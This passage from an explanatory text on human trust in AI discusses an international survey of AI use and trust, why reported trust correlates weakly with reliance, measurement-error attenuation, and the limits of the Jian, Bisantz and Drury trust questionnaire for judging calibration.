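One of the largest international surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, about two thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI.

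Using a system without trusting it can be consistent, because reliance also depends on the stakes. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 60% chance of producing a usable email. If a good draft saves five minutes and a bad one wastes two, using the AI saves 2.2 minutes on average. The same person would be right to refuse medical advice that had a 60% chance of being correct. A survey question about trust in "AI" covers both cases, so the answer can't predict reliance in either one very well.

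The survey can't show how much of the reliance on unevaluated output was over-reliance, since some of it presumably involved low-stakes tasks such as writing birthday messages. The admitted mistakes are more worrying, but the survey doesn't give the total number of uses needed to calculate an error rate, and people can report only the mistakes they noticed.

Studies that measure both trust and behaviour in the same people often find only a weak connection between them. In Zahedi's robot experiment, the correlation between trust and watching was −0.21, and Lin and colleagues describe radiologists who relied equally on advice they rated differently. Shaw and Nave, however, found that higher reported trust was associated with following more wrong answers.

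Part of the weakness comes from measurement. If a questionnaire or a record of behaviour contains random error, the correlation between them shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioural measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. Reasonable values would be 0.8 for a good questionnaire and 0.6 for ten rounds of behaviour. With those values, an observed correlation of −0.21 implies a true one of about −0.30, which is still weak, so measurement error can't account for most of the gap. Workload, stakes and the effort of checking can account for most of it, as the example of the code reviewers shows. Their checking fell by far more than any change in their opinion of AI seems likely to explain.

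Questionnaires and behaviour also often concern different things. A person may trust a coding agent in general but doubt one command, or the reverse. Ratings of a system's general quality are therefore better at predicting how often people use it than which of its answers they accept. To predict which answers people accept, researchers need to ask about individual answers.

### What the questionnaires measure

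Many experiments use a questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), which asks people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with twelve statements about a system. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. The other seven are mostly positive, for example that the system is reliable, that it has integrity and that the person is familiar with it. Researchers often reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve.

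The average mixes beliefs that Lee and See keep apart, in particular how well a system performs and what purpose its designers had. Two users of a coding agent could have the same score even if one thinks it is accurate but suspects its maker of collecting data, and the other thinks it is honest but makes a lot of mistakes. The first might approve every command but keep confidential files away from it, while the second might share the files but read every command, yet their scores would predict the same behaviour. Familiarity causes a different problem, because it rises with use even if the system turns out to be bad.

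Such a questionnaire can't establish calibration either. If a hospital's software is right on 80% of scans, no score from 1 to 7 is the correct amount of trust in it. Researchers can still vary the software's accuracy and see whether the scores change with it, which is Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. To find out whether a radiologist trusts the software too much, they would do better to show her a scan and ask how many of the next 100 like it the software will get right. They can then compare her answer directly with the results. Her answer won't show whether she thinks the developer is honest, so researchers interested in both need to ask two separate questions.
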